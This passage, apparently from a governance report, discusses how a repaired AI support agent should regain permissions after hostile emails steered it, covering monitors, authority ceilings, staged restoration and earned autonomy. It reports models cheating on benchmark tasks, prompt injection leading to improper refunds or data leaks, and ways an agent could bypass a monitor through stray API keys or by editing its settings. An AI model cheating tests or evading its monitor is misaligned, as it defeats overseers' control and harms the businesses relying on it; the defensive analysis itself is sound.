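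Finding the failure did not always stop the unsafe program from running. In another 48 series of rewrites, software chose which program to run from an archive of earlier versions. When it relied on old scores, it kept 22 unsafe programs through 100 rounds of rewriting, even though every affected archive contained a correct alternative. When it rescored the programs with current tests, it chose one that passed them in all 48 series. Separately written tests still found six of those 48 programs unsafe, so rescoring with a narrow set of tests can also miss unsafe programs.

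Rejecting a bad repair can leave an unsafe program running. In 14 comparisons, the current program was unsafe and both proposed replacements failed their tests. A rule of keeping the current program left the unsafe one running in all 14, while a rule of returning to the original restored safety each time. But older versions aren't always safe, since some programs that had passed the earlier tests failed the new ones. Zhang and colleagues would check the older version against current conditions and pause the agent if nothing passes.

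These were small programs in artificial tasks, and the researchers chose a change that would break a tempting shortcut, so the rates are weak evidence of how often working agents fail in this way. But the retailer's situation is similar in that any tests from the agent's launch predate its file-sharing connector. Even if those tests showed that the agent would not email customer records to strangers, they would not show whether it would share them through a public link.

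A more capable model can also make old results obsolete by finding routes that its predecessor missed. Luo and colleagues compared models on 49 benchmark tasks that all of them had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% of the tasks and the later Fable 5 on 73%, including 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 had not. The rate fell to 11% for Fable 5.1, on a slightly smaller set of tasks. The models did not all run under identical conditions, so the differences may not come entirely from the models. Even so, a vendor can't assume that an environment that contained one model will contain the next.

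The retailer should record the model, instructions, tools, memory and connected services used in each test, along with the result, who did the testing and how long they spent. When part of this setup changes, the retailer can then see which tests to repeat. A new connector might require only tests of what the agent can now read and share. If the vendor replaces the model two weeks after the 300 clean tests, the 1% limit no longer applies, and the retailer has to run all 300 again.

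## How can a rule decide whether old permissions survive a change in the agent?

A new model makes the retailer's old test results obsolete but leaves the agent's permissions in force. Instead of reviewing the permissions after every update, the manager could write a rule into the original grant that lists the changes they may survive.

Zhaoxi Zhang and Xiaomei Zhang set out such a rule in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, which they published in July 2026. Authorisation continuity, as they call it, is the problem of whether a grant is still valid for the agent that now holds it. Zhang and Zhang divide the problem into three questions:

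1. Has the agent or its task changed in a way that matters to this grant?
2. If the grant is still valid, which permissions should be active now?
3. Which effects must the grant never allow, however good the later evidence?

A rule needs to check separately whether the agent's model has changed and whether its mistakes could now cost more. If the vendor moves the support agent to another company's model, the agent may be able to do the same things as before, but the manager has not assessed the new model. If the agent starts paying refunds instead of drafting them, its model and tools are the same, but a mistake costs much more.

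A more capable agent isn't automatically entitled to more access. Zhang and Zhang distinguish between an agent's competence (what it can work out), the actions its tools offer, and its authority (what the surrounding systems let it do). A better model increases the agent's competence but not the other two.

### The envelope, the ceiling and active authority

In this model, a grant has a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change it may survive. It also has an effect ceiling, B, the set of all effects the grant can ever allow. An effect is a result outside the agent, such as a payment or a new file link. The agent starts with an active authority, P<sub>0</sub>, the part of B it can use straight away.

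A monitor, which is a separate program that the agent can't alter, checks each action before it takes effect. As the work goes on, the agent's software may propose a different set of permissions, written P<sub>t</sub><sup>prop</sup> for time t. The monitor then sets the active authority to:

P<sub>t</sub> = P<sub>t</sub><sup>prop</sup> ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means the items in both sets, so anything outside the ceiling is removed from the proposal. Only a new grant from the user can change B.

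Below the ceiling, the monitor accepts any reduction in an agent's authority. It accepts an addition, or a swap of one permission for another, only with the kind of evidence that the grant specifies.

The envelope check is separate from the ceiling check. The monitor labels each relevant change since the user made the grant. If the envelope doesn't include one of those labels, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if every active permission is within the ceiling. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also describes the two checks as independent.

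These rules make it easier to contain a flaw than to restore access afterwards. Cutting an agent's access needs no evidence because it is a reduction. Restoring that access counts as an increase, even if the agent only regains what it had before, so the grant's evidence condition applies. A fix can restore access automatically only if whoever wrote the grant decided that this kind of fix was enough evidence.

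### Six kinds of change, and where a patch belongs

To write an envelope, the manager has to know what might change. Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change, which the table applies to the retailer.

| Class | Example at the retailer | Why the old grant may no longer fit | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, new instructions or an update to the memory | The agent chooses its actions differently | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the envelope lists the change |
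| Capability | The file-sharing connector, or a tool that now works differently | The agent may be able to cause new effects | Recalculate its active authority, then narrow it or request a limited grant |
| Delegation | A helper agent that handles refunds | An agent nobody assessed may use the authority | Give the helper only what its part of the job needs |
| Task phase | A move from drafting refunds to paying them | Mistakes are harder to undo | Activate permissions separately for each phase |
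| Trust context | Text from a customer's email that becomes a stored note | Untrusted text may steer later actions | Record where notes came from, limit what the agent keeps, and review serious actions |
| Enforcement | A change to the refund limit, the approval prompts or the logs | The safeguard that made the grant acceptable may be weaker | Stop the agent, and allow such changes only through a route it doesn't control |

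The classes overlap. For example, when the agent saves a customer's email as a rule for later, both its trust context and its control state change. Changes of task phase are the easiest to miss because the agent's model, instructions and tools can all stay the same.

Changes in trust context are hard to judge from a memory's content alone. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an accurate memory can still carry more authority than its source justifies. After an agent condenses its notes, the text may no longer show how much to trust it.

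Security patches have no class of their own, because they can change almost any part of an agent. Anthropic's correction to Claude Code's list of safe commands changed enforcement, OpenAI's new model for Atlas changed control state, and a patch that rewrites a tool changes the agent's capability. An envelope should therefore describe what a patch may change instead of just listing "security updates".

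A patch that only strengthens a check gives little reason to doubt the grant, so it makes sense to list such patches in the envelope. But if an agent can install its own patches with its ordinary permissions, it may also be able to weaken the checks on itself. Zhang and Zhang would allow changes to enforcement only through someone with more authority than the agent.

### The support agent's grant as sets

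Suppose the manager had written the original grant in this form. Small refunds are up to £50, and large refunds are above £50 and up to £200. The manager expects the agent to need product manuals and large refunds later, so both are in the ceiling but not yet active.

- B = {read inbox, read customer records, small refunds, large refunds, post to chat, read manuals}
- P<sub>0</sub> = {read inbox, read customer records, small refunds, post to chat}
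- Envelope = {code fixes that leave the model, instructions, memory and tools unchanged; new connectors from the company's approved list}

For any increase in active authority, someone outside the support team has to test the agent and sign off the result.

**A patch inside the envelope.** The vendor discovers that its software sometimes skips the order-number check before a small refund. The retailer cuts the agent's active authority to {read inbox, post to chat} while the vendor fixes the code. Nothing else changes, so the grant survives. The retailer then proposes the original four permissions. Two of these add to the current set, so a colleague tests the agent and signs off. The active authority becomes P<sub>0</sub> ∩ B, which is P<sub>0</sub>. The manager doesn't have to decide again because the original grant already covers this case.

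The vendor patches the agent by replacing its model, to make it resist hostile emails. The envelope doesn't list new models, so the monitor suspends the whole grant, even though the proposed permissions are the same four as before and all of them are in B. The manager has to issue a new grant or leave the agent off. The new grant could have a lower ceiling, perhaps one without refunds, since the agent reads email from strangers.

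**A request above the ceiling.** A colleague adds the file-sharing connector, which is on the approved list, so the grant survives. The agent's software proposes the original permissions plus two that the connector offers, reading manuals and creating public links:

{read inbox, read customer records, small refunds, post to chat, read manuals, create public links} ∩ B = {read inbox, read customer records, small refunds, post to chat, read manuals}

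The agent can read manuals once someone has tested and approved this, but it can't create public links. A year of faultless work wouldn't change that, because only a new grant can add an effect to B.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent can't take its effects beyond the ceiling if certain conditions hold. They call this non-amplification. They distinguish Req(a), the set of effects the monitor finds in a request for action a, from Eff(S, a), the set of effects that actually follow from a when the agent is in state S. X ⊆ Y means that everything in set X is also in set Y.

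The theorem has four conditions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. Whenever the monitor admits an action, Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).
3. All active authority, including any that the agent passes to other agents, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
4. The agent has no control over the monitor.

If they all hold, every protected effect lies within at least one ceiling that a user issued.

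To see why, take any action the monitor admits under a grant. By the second condition, its actual effects are all in the request. The monitor admits a request only if everything in it is in the active authority, P<sub>t</sub>. The active authority is in turn inside B, because the monitor removed anything else. This gives:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P<sub>t</sub> ⊆ B

Since every protected effect passes through the monitor, the same reasoning covers all of them. The third condition extends it to helpers, and the fourth ensures that the monitor applies these checks. The argument holds however many times the agent has changed.

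The proof is short because the conditions do most of the work, and they are difficult to meet in practice.

| Condition | What the retailer would need | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | One controlled route to payments, records and files | The agent finds a forgotten API key and calls the payment service directly |
| Sound requests | A full account of what each tool will do | A tool for fetching manuals also creates a public link |
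| Contained delegation | Helpers that receive only part of the agent's authority | A helper inherits every token on the machine |
| Monitor integrity | A monitor, grant records and logs that the agent can't edit | The agent's ordinary file access includes the monitor's settings |

Sound requests may be the hardest condition to meet, because the monitor needs up-to-date information about what the agent can do. Zhang and Zhang prove that the theorem fails without it. In their example, an agent's software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then requests an ordinary local test, but the results now go to an outside server. The monitor applies its rule correctly to outdated information, so it admits the request every time.

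A product's permission settings do not reliably show what an agent can do. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested 599 possible outcomes and found that the coding agent OpenCode could reach the same 537 under either of two settings, although one of them restricts file editing.

The theorem also covers only individual effects. An agent could still combine permitted steps into a forbidden result, and preventing that would require controls that track information from one action to the next.

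The envelope has a similar gap. Two changes that are each on the list may be dangerous together, such as a new software component and a settings change that jointly open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main problem their model leaves open. They suggest that before each action the monitor should also estimate everything the agent could now do, and refuse if any of it falls outside the grant. The estimate has to err on the high side, so the monitor would sometimes stop harmless work.

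### What simpler rules miss

Organisations already use simpler rules to decide when a grant ends. Under session-wide access, a user approves the agent once and no later change ends the approval. Exact-state binding ties the approval to a digital fingerprint of the agent, so altering a single character changes the fingerprint and ends the approval. Tool-list binding ends the approval only when the agent's list of tools changes. The table shows what each rule would do to the support agent's grant.

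| Change at the retailer | Session-wide access | Exact-state binding | Tool-list binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| The vendor installs a new model with the same tools | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| A colleague adds the file-sharing connector | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| The agent starts paying refunds it used to draft, with tools it already had | Continues | Continues if the fingerprint covers only the agent's files | Continues |

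Session-wide access does not detect any change in the agent. In the extreme version that Zhang and Zhang describe, it also has no ceiling. The theorem is then true but useless, because every effect lies within an unlimited set. An ordinary OAuth connection is somewhat better because its scopes act as a rough ceiling, but its token stays valid after any change to the agent behind it.

Exact-state binding catches the most changes but treats them all alike. If the fingerprint includes the agent's memory and the agent saves a note after each of its 2,000 daily emails, the agent will lose its grant 2,000 times a day. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that this rule also rejects a new version that does less than the old one. The retailer would need fresh approval for a patch that only removed a dangerous tool. The rule can still miss a change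 if an outside company hosts the model and updates it without changing its name.

A rule that ties permissions to the agent's tool list would detect the file-sharing connector but miss the new model and the memory. It can also miss a change to a tool that keeps its name.

An envelope, which lists the permitted changes, can allow the spelling correction and block the new model. Unlike the simpler rules, it requires someone to write the list and the monitor to classify each change correctly.

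### Evidence for giving a permission back

The theorem makes weak evidence less dangerous, because the agent's active authority cannot rise above B even if someone fakes all of the evidence. The retailer could therefore use an agent's error rate to decide when to activate a permission, as long as it would accept the consequences if the error rate were misleading.

A rule can't rely on a record of good performance to keep the agent below the ceiling on its permissions. Suppose large refunds become active after 100 small ones without a complaint. Someone who can steer the agent could have it pay 100 proper small refunds and then start on the large ones. The manager should therefore treat large refunds as within an attacker's reach from the first day. If the grant also requires a signature from the finance team, large refunds stay out of reach until the team signs. Zhang and Zhang accept this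 kind of gradual increase, but they object to earned-autonomy schemes in which good performance can raise the ceiling itself.

Active authority also tends to grow. Evidence that once justified a permission stays on file, so the agent's software can keep proposing every permission the agent has ever qualified for. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping permissions the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last phase of its task. An ordinary mistake can then affect less, but the worst case is just as bad, because the agent can earn a dropped permission back the same way as before.

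The model does not specify when old evidence stops counting. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that evidence should count only if it is valid and applicable to present conditions. If the agent's underlying model changed, for example, the report of the retailer's 300 clean tests would still be valid but no longer applicable. The permissions that depended on it should shrink, and can recover once new tests support them, but never beyond a ceiling the user has set.

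Shajari's system also handles actions already in a queue. It numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches the current number to every action it approves. In one example, it approves a trading order under version 41, then new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. The system rejects the order at the final check because its number is out of date. At the retailer, this would stop refunds that the agent had queued before anyone discovered the flaw. Shajari tested a prototype only in simulated trading, where it reduced and restored authority as intended and rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker.

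A stricter rule applies to permissions that someone has revoked. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) studies web applications, not AI agents. Its software watches an application's traffic from outside and works out which users may do what to which records. A successful request doesn't prove that the user was entitled to make it, because the application may have a flaw that lets people into other users' records.

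Once the software marks a permission as revoked, only an explicit reauthorisation can restore it, and this must come from a different source than the evidence behind the revocation. Later successful requests don't restore the permission, because the same flaw may have let them through. Each action also needs its own reauthorisation, so a user who regains the right to read a document doesn't regain the right to delete it. The software normally restores a permission provisionally and confirms it only after at least two independent sources have supported it since the revocation.

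Suppose the retailer revoked the agent's refund permission because its payment logs showed improper refunds. Under this rule, a week of normal entries in the same logs wouldn't restore the permission, but a test by an outside firm could. If the retailer had also revoked access to customer records, restoring that access would need separate evidence.

Lin and colleagues tested their software on 64,400 simulated requests. It blocked every request made after a revocation and never confirmed a permission that the user had lacked from the start. When they removed either the requirement for independent sources or the quarantine for doubtful evidence, the software confirmed all such permissions.

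This caution also led the software to flag 33.65% of legitimate requests. If the same share of the retailer's 2,000 daily emails needed a person's attention, staff would review about 670 a day, which would take nearly 34 hours at three minutes each. The software passed every request in the group with two independent sources and flagged every legitimate request in the group with only one. A small retailer may find it hard to obtain a second source. The researchers used no real applications, and they checked reauthorisation only in a basic test of the mechanism.

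### Copies and older versions

Zhang and Zhang's model follows one agent through a series of changes. Zhu and Wang call it the "strongest direct predecessor" of their own work, which deals with agents that exist in several versions at once. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent with permission to spend 100 units produces two successors. Each passes the continuity check and stays within the ceiling, but if both inherit the full grant, they can spend 200 units together. Zhu and Wang's rules would require the successors to share the original 100 units.

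A security fix can create the same problem if the vendor starts the repaired agent before shutting down the flawed one, because both may be able to pay refunds for a time. Zhu and Wang propose that the old version lose its authority in the same step that gives authority to the new one. If someone revokes an agent's authority, versions descended from it lose whatever depended on that authority, even if they were offline at the time.

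Their rules also apply when an organisation undoes a bad update by going back to an earlier version. The restored agent gets a new identity and needs a new authorisation decision, even if its code is identical to an approved version. Otherwise, going back could restore a permission that someone has since revoked, or a spending limit that the agent has already used up.

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and ran 32 test decisions through it in each of two set-ups. All 64 results matched the rules. They also tested it with code from two public projects in which agents modify themselves. In both, the prototype let the new version act and refused the old one, though in one project the researchers' own software supplied the change to the agent. Nobody has yet reported using the prototype in a working service.

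### What nobody has measured

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* contains no experiments, so it is unclear how often ordinary changes would suspend a grant or how much work that would create. Zhang and Zhang propose that a first study should record four things:

- how often old grants remain in force after a change
- how often an agent then causes effects outside its original limits
- how often harmless changes suspend a grant
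- how often users have to approve the agent again.

*When Consent Outlives Context*, which cites their work, measured something close to the first of these for stored approvals, but it did not test whether an envelope would have helped.

Zhang and Zhang also give no general method for choosing the ceiling. If the retailer sets it too low, staff will have to issue new grants for routine work, while if it is too high, the theorem will hold but offer little protection. The manager's original decision allowed refunds of up to £200, so a ceiling based on it would have included them. A hostile email could then have led the agent to pay £200 refunds to strangers without any effect outside B.

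## Who should decide, and how should access be given back?

The retailer now has a repaired agent with an empty memory, and none of 300 hostile test emails steered it. Someone still has to decide what it may do. Restoring the old permissions is one of five options, and the retailer can choose a different option for each permission.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restore in full | The old grant was sound, and the fix returns the agent to what someone approved | Claude Code, once Anthropic had corrected its list of safe commands |
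| Restore less | The old grant went beyond what the work needs | A procurement agent that can read contracts again but can't approve payments |
| Restore with conditions | The work needs the permission, but the evidence for the fix is limited | OpenAI's long-running model, which returned under closer monitoring |
| Replace the agent | The work matters, but this agent can't do it at an acceptable risk | A web form for refund requests, with no language model reading them |
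| Retire the agent | Nobody needs the work, or nobody will take responsibility for it | An agent left over from a finished project |

An organisation doesn't have to replace an agent with another agent. For repetitive work, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise considering other solutions too, including dropping tasks of little value. An organisation can also combine these decisions, as Salesforce did when it reconnected Salesloft's other products but kept Drift disabled.

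### Who makes the decision

The owner of a data source or service should decide whether an agent regains access to it, because the owner will have to deal with any harm. At the retailer, the support manager approved all four permissions. But the finance director has to account for improper refunds, and whoever is responsible for customer data has to deal with a leak, so each of them should approve the permission that concerns them. Similarly, in a US federal agency, a named authorising official accepts a system's risk.

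Other people supply the evidence. The vendor knows what it changed and can keep an unsafe product offline, but it doesn't know how much a leak would harm the retailer. The operator, here the retailer's IT staff, can look for leftovers and enforce limits. An independent reviewer, who had no part in the fix, can test whether the fix works.

Riskier permissions justify approval from more people. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, requires an agent's technical owner and business owner to approve every increase in its independence. The security team must also agree before the agent can act without prior approval, and a risk committee must agree before it can work largely unsupervised.

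The engineer who made the fix shouldn't decide alone. Engineers test for the problems they thought of, and many of the patches in the research described earlier failed against a second attack. The engineer is also probably under pressure to get the service running again. Even an engineer who understood the code perfectly couldn't learn from it how much money the company is willing to risk.

Companies already separate duties in this way for their staff, so that the person who requests a payment doesn't also approve it. Shajari points out that professional judgement and fear of losing a job also restrain employees, and that agents have no direct equivalent. Independent approval therefore matters more for agents. The agent should have no say in the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and to have designers or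 operators, rather than the agent, choose which actions need a person's approval.

If a small retailer has only one engineer, that engineer can gather the evidence as long as a colleague runs the tests and the owner signs the decision. The signature adds little protection if the owner doesn't understand the request, so the engineer should describe each permission by the worst thing it allows, such as "can pay £200 to anyone who emails us", rather than by the name of its OAuth scope.

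### When nobody owns the agent

Many companies may have agents with no obvious owner. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks in 2026. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. The inactive agents kept their credentials and connections. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of them through an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts an agent without checking who sent the request. Tal Baron, Arrakis's chief executive, said nobody removes unused agents because "in most companies nobody owns it".

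Arrakis is a security vendor, and its customers may not be typical. An agent that prepares a quarterly report would also look dormant after 60 days, so the 180-day figure is better evidence of neglect. If that figure held for a company with 200 enabled agents, 88 of them would have been idle for six months. If a vendor's patch then fixed all 200, a policy of restoring access after every patch would also switch the 88 idle agents back on.

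An agent without an owner should stay off. An agent that hasn't run for six months provides little or no service, so even a small risk justifies leaving it suspended. The security team can set a deadline for someone to claim an ownerless agent. If no one does, the team can revoke its credentials and delete it, keeping a copy of its settings in case it does an annual job. Anyone who claims the agent should have to justify its permissions again, because the old ones may have been granted for a job that no longer exists.

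A register makes such agents easier to find. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a trusted list of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. If the list also names each agent's owner, the company can look for a new owner when an employee leaves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) has since expanded the Alliance's earlier framework into one through which "Agent Owners" govern their agents.

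### What each permission could cost

The retailer's 300 clean tests are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 1%, which would mean up to about 7.3 successful attacks a year from 730 hostile emails. The owners can multiply that number by the cost of one successful attack and compare the result with the yearly value of the permission.

Suppose the agent normally pays 40 refunds a day, averaging £50, and creates public links to 20 product manuals. Staff paid £15 an hour could process each refund or link by hand in three minutes. Suppose also that a leak of customer records would cost £50,000.

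| | Paying refunds | Creating public links |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one successful attack | £200 | £50,000 |
| Possible loss in a year (7.3 successes) | £1,460 | £365,000 |
| Cost of having staff do the work for a year | £10,950 | £5,475 |
| Decision | Return it, with limits | Withhold it |

The same fix, with the same test results, therefore justifies returning one permission and withholding the other. Public links would be worth the risk only if the retailer expected no more than about 0.11 leaks a year, which means an attack success rate of no more than 0.015%. Showing this would take about 20,000 tests without a successful attack. Publishing the manuals on the company's website would be far cheaper, and the agent would then not need the permission.

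A leak also requires the agent to read customer records. None of its four original permissions lets it send data outside the company, so withholding public links is enough to prevent such a leak, and the agent can still look up orders. If the retailer later allowed the agent to email customers, it would have to reconsider the agent's access to the records.

The comparison depends on several assumptions.

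- The true success rate is 1%, the upper limit from the tests. It may be much lower.
- One email in 1,000 is hostile, and each column treats all of them as attempts at that one effect. The two losses are alternatives, so the retailer shouldn't add them together.
- Every leak costs the full £50,000. A second leak of the same records might cost less, while a large leak could cost much more.
- The payment service enforces the £200 limit, so a hostile email can't talk the agent into paying more.
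- Real attacks resemble the test emails.

The decision on refunds depends most on that last assumption. One reusable email that always worked could cost £146,000 a year, as calculated earlier, which is far more than the permission is worth. Capping total refunds at £3,000 a day would leave room for a busy day and prevent the £400,000 loss that was possible under the old grant, but it wouldn't catch two improper refunds a day. Someone could catch those by comparing refunds with orders and returned goods every week, which would limit the loss from a slow attack to about 14 refunds, or £2,800.

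### Returning access in stages

The retailer can return the permissions it has approved in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends phased deployment, in which an agent's access and independence grow as operators come to understand it, and shrink after failures. A staged return applies the same idea to a repaired agent. The table gives one possible plan.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Test before the stage begins | Expires after | Suspend the agent if |
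|---|---|---|---|---|
| New credentials | Connect to a test account | The old tokens and keys no longer work | 1 week | Anyone tries an old credential |
| Reading | Read the inbox and customer records, and draft its work for staff | None of 300 hostile emails steers it | 2 weeks | It requests a tool it doesn't have |
| Limited writing | Post to internal chat, and prepare refunds for staff to pay | It handles last month's genuine requests correctly | 4 weeks | Staff reject more than one refund in 20 |
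| Actions that are hard to reverse | Pay refunds of up to £200 each and £3,000 a day | The payment service refuses £201, and anything above the daily cap | 6 months | A refund has no matching order |

The owner can approve the next stage as soon as its test succeeds, without waiting for the current stage to expire. Access ends on the expiry date unless a person, rather than the agent's software, approves a renewal. Suspending access should need no approval. For the riskiest actions, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them.

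The agent regains permission for hard-to-reverse actions last, because monitoring can't undo them. For example, the gym-booking assistant publicised by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) couldn't put a customer back on a waiting list after removing them. A wrong message in the retailer's internal chat is easier to correct than a payment to a stranger.

Read access isn't always the safest permission to return first, though. The Alliance rates read-only agents as the lowest risk because the damage is limited to disclosed information, mistaken analysis and wasted resources. But disclosure is the most damaging thing that could happen at the retailer, which can return read access early only because it has withheld public links. A hospital might reasonably let an agent book appointments before letting it read patients' notes.

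Time spent in a stage shows how the agent handles ordinary work but provides little evidence about how it handles attacks. In two weeks the agent would read 28,000 emails, only about 28 of them hostile. Even if none of those attacks succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 10%, ten times the limit from the 300 tests. The two weeks therefore can't replace the tests, but they may expose a leftover setting or a repair that makes the agent reject genuine complaints.

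Restoring access in stages also makes caution cheaper. Having staff pay the refunds for four weeks would cost £840, while keeping the whole agent switched off for that long would cost £42,000.

### What to write down

Someone will eventually ask why the agent can pay refunds, perhaps after the people who decided have left. Salomon and colleagues propose a minimum record for excess authority in coding agents, and most of it also suits a decision to restore access. The record includes what the agent could cause, the evidence for what people had authorised, who accepted any remaining risk, and the date an exception ends. The retailer's record might look like this.

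| What to record | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| The agent | The model, instructions, tools and memory that the testers used |
| The flaw and the fix | Some emails could steer the agent; the vendor's account of its repair |
| The search for misuse | The logs, links and stored notes that staff checked, and any gaps |
| The test results | No successes in 300 attempts, with the testers' names and the date |
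| Permissions returned | Inbox, customer records, internal chat, and refunds within both caps |
| Permissions withheld | Public links, because the possible loss is £365,000 a year |
| Accepted risk | Up to £1,460 a year in improper refunds, on the assumptions above |
| People | Who made the fix, who tested it, and which owner approved each permission |
| Conditions | The daily cap, the weekly comparison with orders, and the suspension triggers |
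| End of the decision | The expiry date, and the changes to the agent that require a new decision |

The entry for withheld permissions is easy to leave out because withholding a permission takes no action. Without it, a colleague who wants the agent to share a manual next spring may reconnect the file-sharing service, just as someone did before the flaw was found. The record should also include any gaps in the search, such as older activity that nobody could check because the email provider keeps logs for only 30 days.

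### Should good performance earn wider access?

Some frameworks would let the repaired agent regain its permissions in stages. The Alliance's scheme has four levels. An Intern agent can only read, and a Junior agent recommends actions for a person to approve. A Senior agent acts and then reports what it did, while a Principal agent works independently within an agreed area. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior before moving up from each level. Before it can become a Senior, people must also have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations. For Senior and Principal agents, the team must have found the root cause of any incident and verified the repair. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

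AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* proposes reducing human oversight separately for each type of operation. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what a person decided and what happened next. If the record stays good for long enough, people move from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and may eventually stop reviewing them individually.

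AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes software that makes such changes automatically. The software scores an agent out of 100 over its latest 50 actions, mostly for accuracy, safety, consistency and compliance. An agent that scores 40 or less can only read and list, while one that scores above 90 gets full access. The software promotes an agent only if its score stays high throughout the 50 actions, but demotes it immediately if its safety score falls below the minimum. It then reinstalls the last version known to be stable.

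These schemes are more practical than a choice between full access and none, because the owner can learn from the agent's real work while mistakes still have only minor consequences. But there is little evidence that they prevent harm. The Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare team that approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations unchanged, and AWS reports no trial in its posts. Both sources also stand to gain from adoption, since Josh Woodruff, who wrote the Alliance's account, runs a company that helps organisations adopt the framework, and AWS sells the platform that its pattern uses.

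Zhang and Zhang cite both organisations' frameworks in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* and object to any version that lets performance raise the outer limit on an agent's authority. A good record suggests that an agent does its job well but doesn't establish that it will resist a hostile email, and the agent often produces much of that record. Zhang and Zhang want at least one piece of evidence that the agent can't create, such as an independent audit or a person's signature.

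The retailer's numbers support them. When one email in 1,000 is hostile, a run of 50 emails contains no attack about 95% of the time. An agent that reads 2,000 emails a day gets through 50 in 36 minutes, so under AWS's sample settings it could qualify for promotion in that time without seeing an attack. AWS partly addresses this by adding artificial test cases to live work and by testing every new version against attacks. A single unauthorised tool call in those tests blocks the release.

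The frameworks also set some fixed limits. AWS expects certain boundaries to stay in place for the foreseeable future, however well the agent has performed, because crossing them would have unacceptable consequences. The Alliance requires people to approve every promotion. In AWS's automated pattern, promotion removes a prohibition, and the agent can then do whatever the remaining policy permits. If the owner has left public links out of that policy, a high score can't add them. But if "full access" at the top level means everything the company's systems allow, the objection is right.

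Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, suggest a rule that suits a repaired agent better. Their system demotes an agent automatically when its work deteriorates, but the agent regains a level only with fresh evidence and a new recorded authorisation from a person. One condition would need changing, because it requires people to have corrected the agent less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier. That is easy to meet after a period of frequent corrections but impossible for an agent that has needed none. Their small experiment measured the quality of an agent's writing and did not test the promotion rule.

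At the retailer, good performance could reasonably determine how soon the agent moves from preparing refunds to paying them, because the finance director has already accepted what misuse might cost. Good performance shouldn't determine whether the agent may create public links.

### The costs of caution

Withholding access takes up staff time and can also leave a customer with a broken kettle waiting days for a reply. Employees may work around the delay, like the developers who switched off their agents' approval prompts. A support worker who wants the public links back might connect the agent to a personal file-sharing account, which would expose the same records without the company knowing. When the retailer withholds a permission, it should provide another way to do the work, such as the manuals on its website.

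Approval fatigue is another drawback, and AWS warns that it shifts blame to staff who have been "placed in a position to fail". The retailer's agent would prepare 14,600 refunds a year. If seven were improper, the approver would see one bad refund in about 2,000, or one every seven weeks, and could easily approve it without noticing.

That also makes approval figures hard to interpret. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped checking. The Alliance's 95% threshold has the same weakness, because a reviewer who accepted everything would give the agent a perfect score. Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, which use planted errors to test whether the reviewer catches them. If the retailer planted two incorrect refunds a week, it would test its reviewer about 100 times a year.

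### When access can return automatically

Agreeing the terms of restoration in advance avoids much of this burden. This approach suits patches for ordinary coding errors that nobody seems to have exploited, but it also depends on which permission is being restored. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easily reversed, but making permissions depend on current risk in areas such as healthcare.

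The advance agreement needs an owner and an expiry date, like any other grant. It should also name the tests that the repaired agent has to pass, and neither the agent nor the engineer who made the fix should control those tests. The owner should be notified each time the agent regains access, so that a series of supposedly minor patches doesn't go unnoticed.

The fix for hostile emails would not qualify, but a later patch for a coding error might. In that case, withholding only the refund permission for a day would cost £30 in staff time. The possible loss is £3,000, so a review would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of that loss by more than one percentage point. The agent's other three permissions save the retailer the remaining £1,470 a day and can cause much less harm while public links stay off, so it makes sense to restore them automatically.
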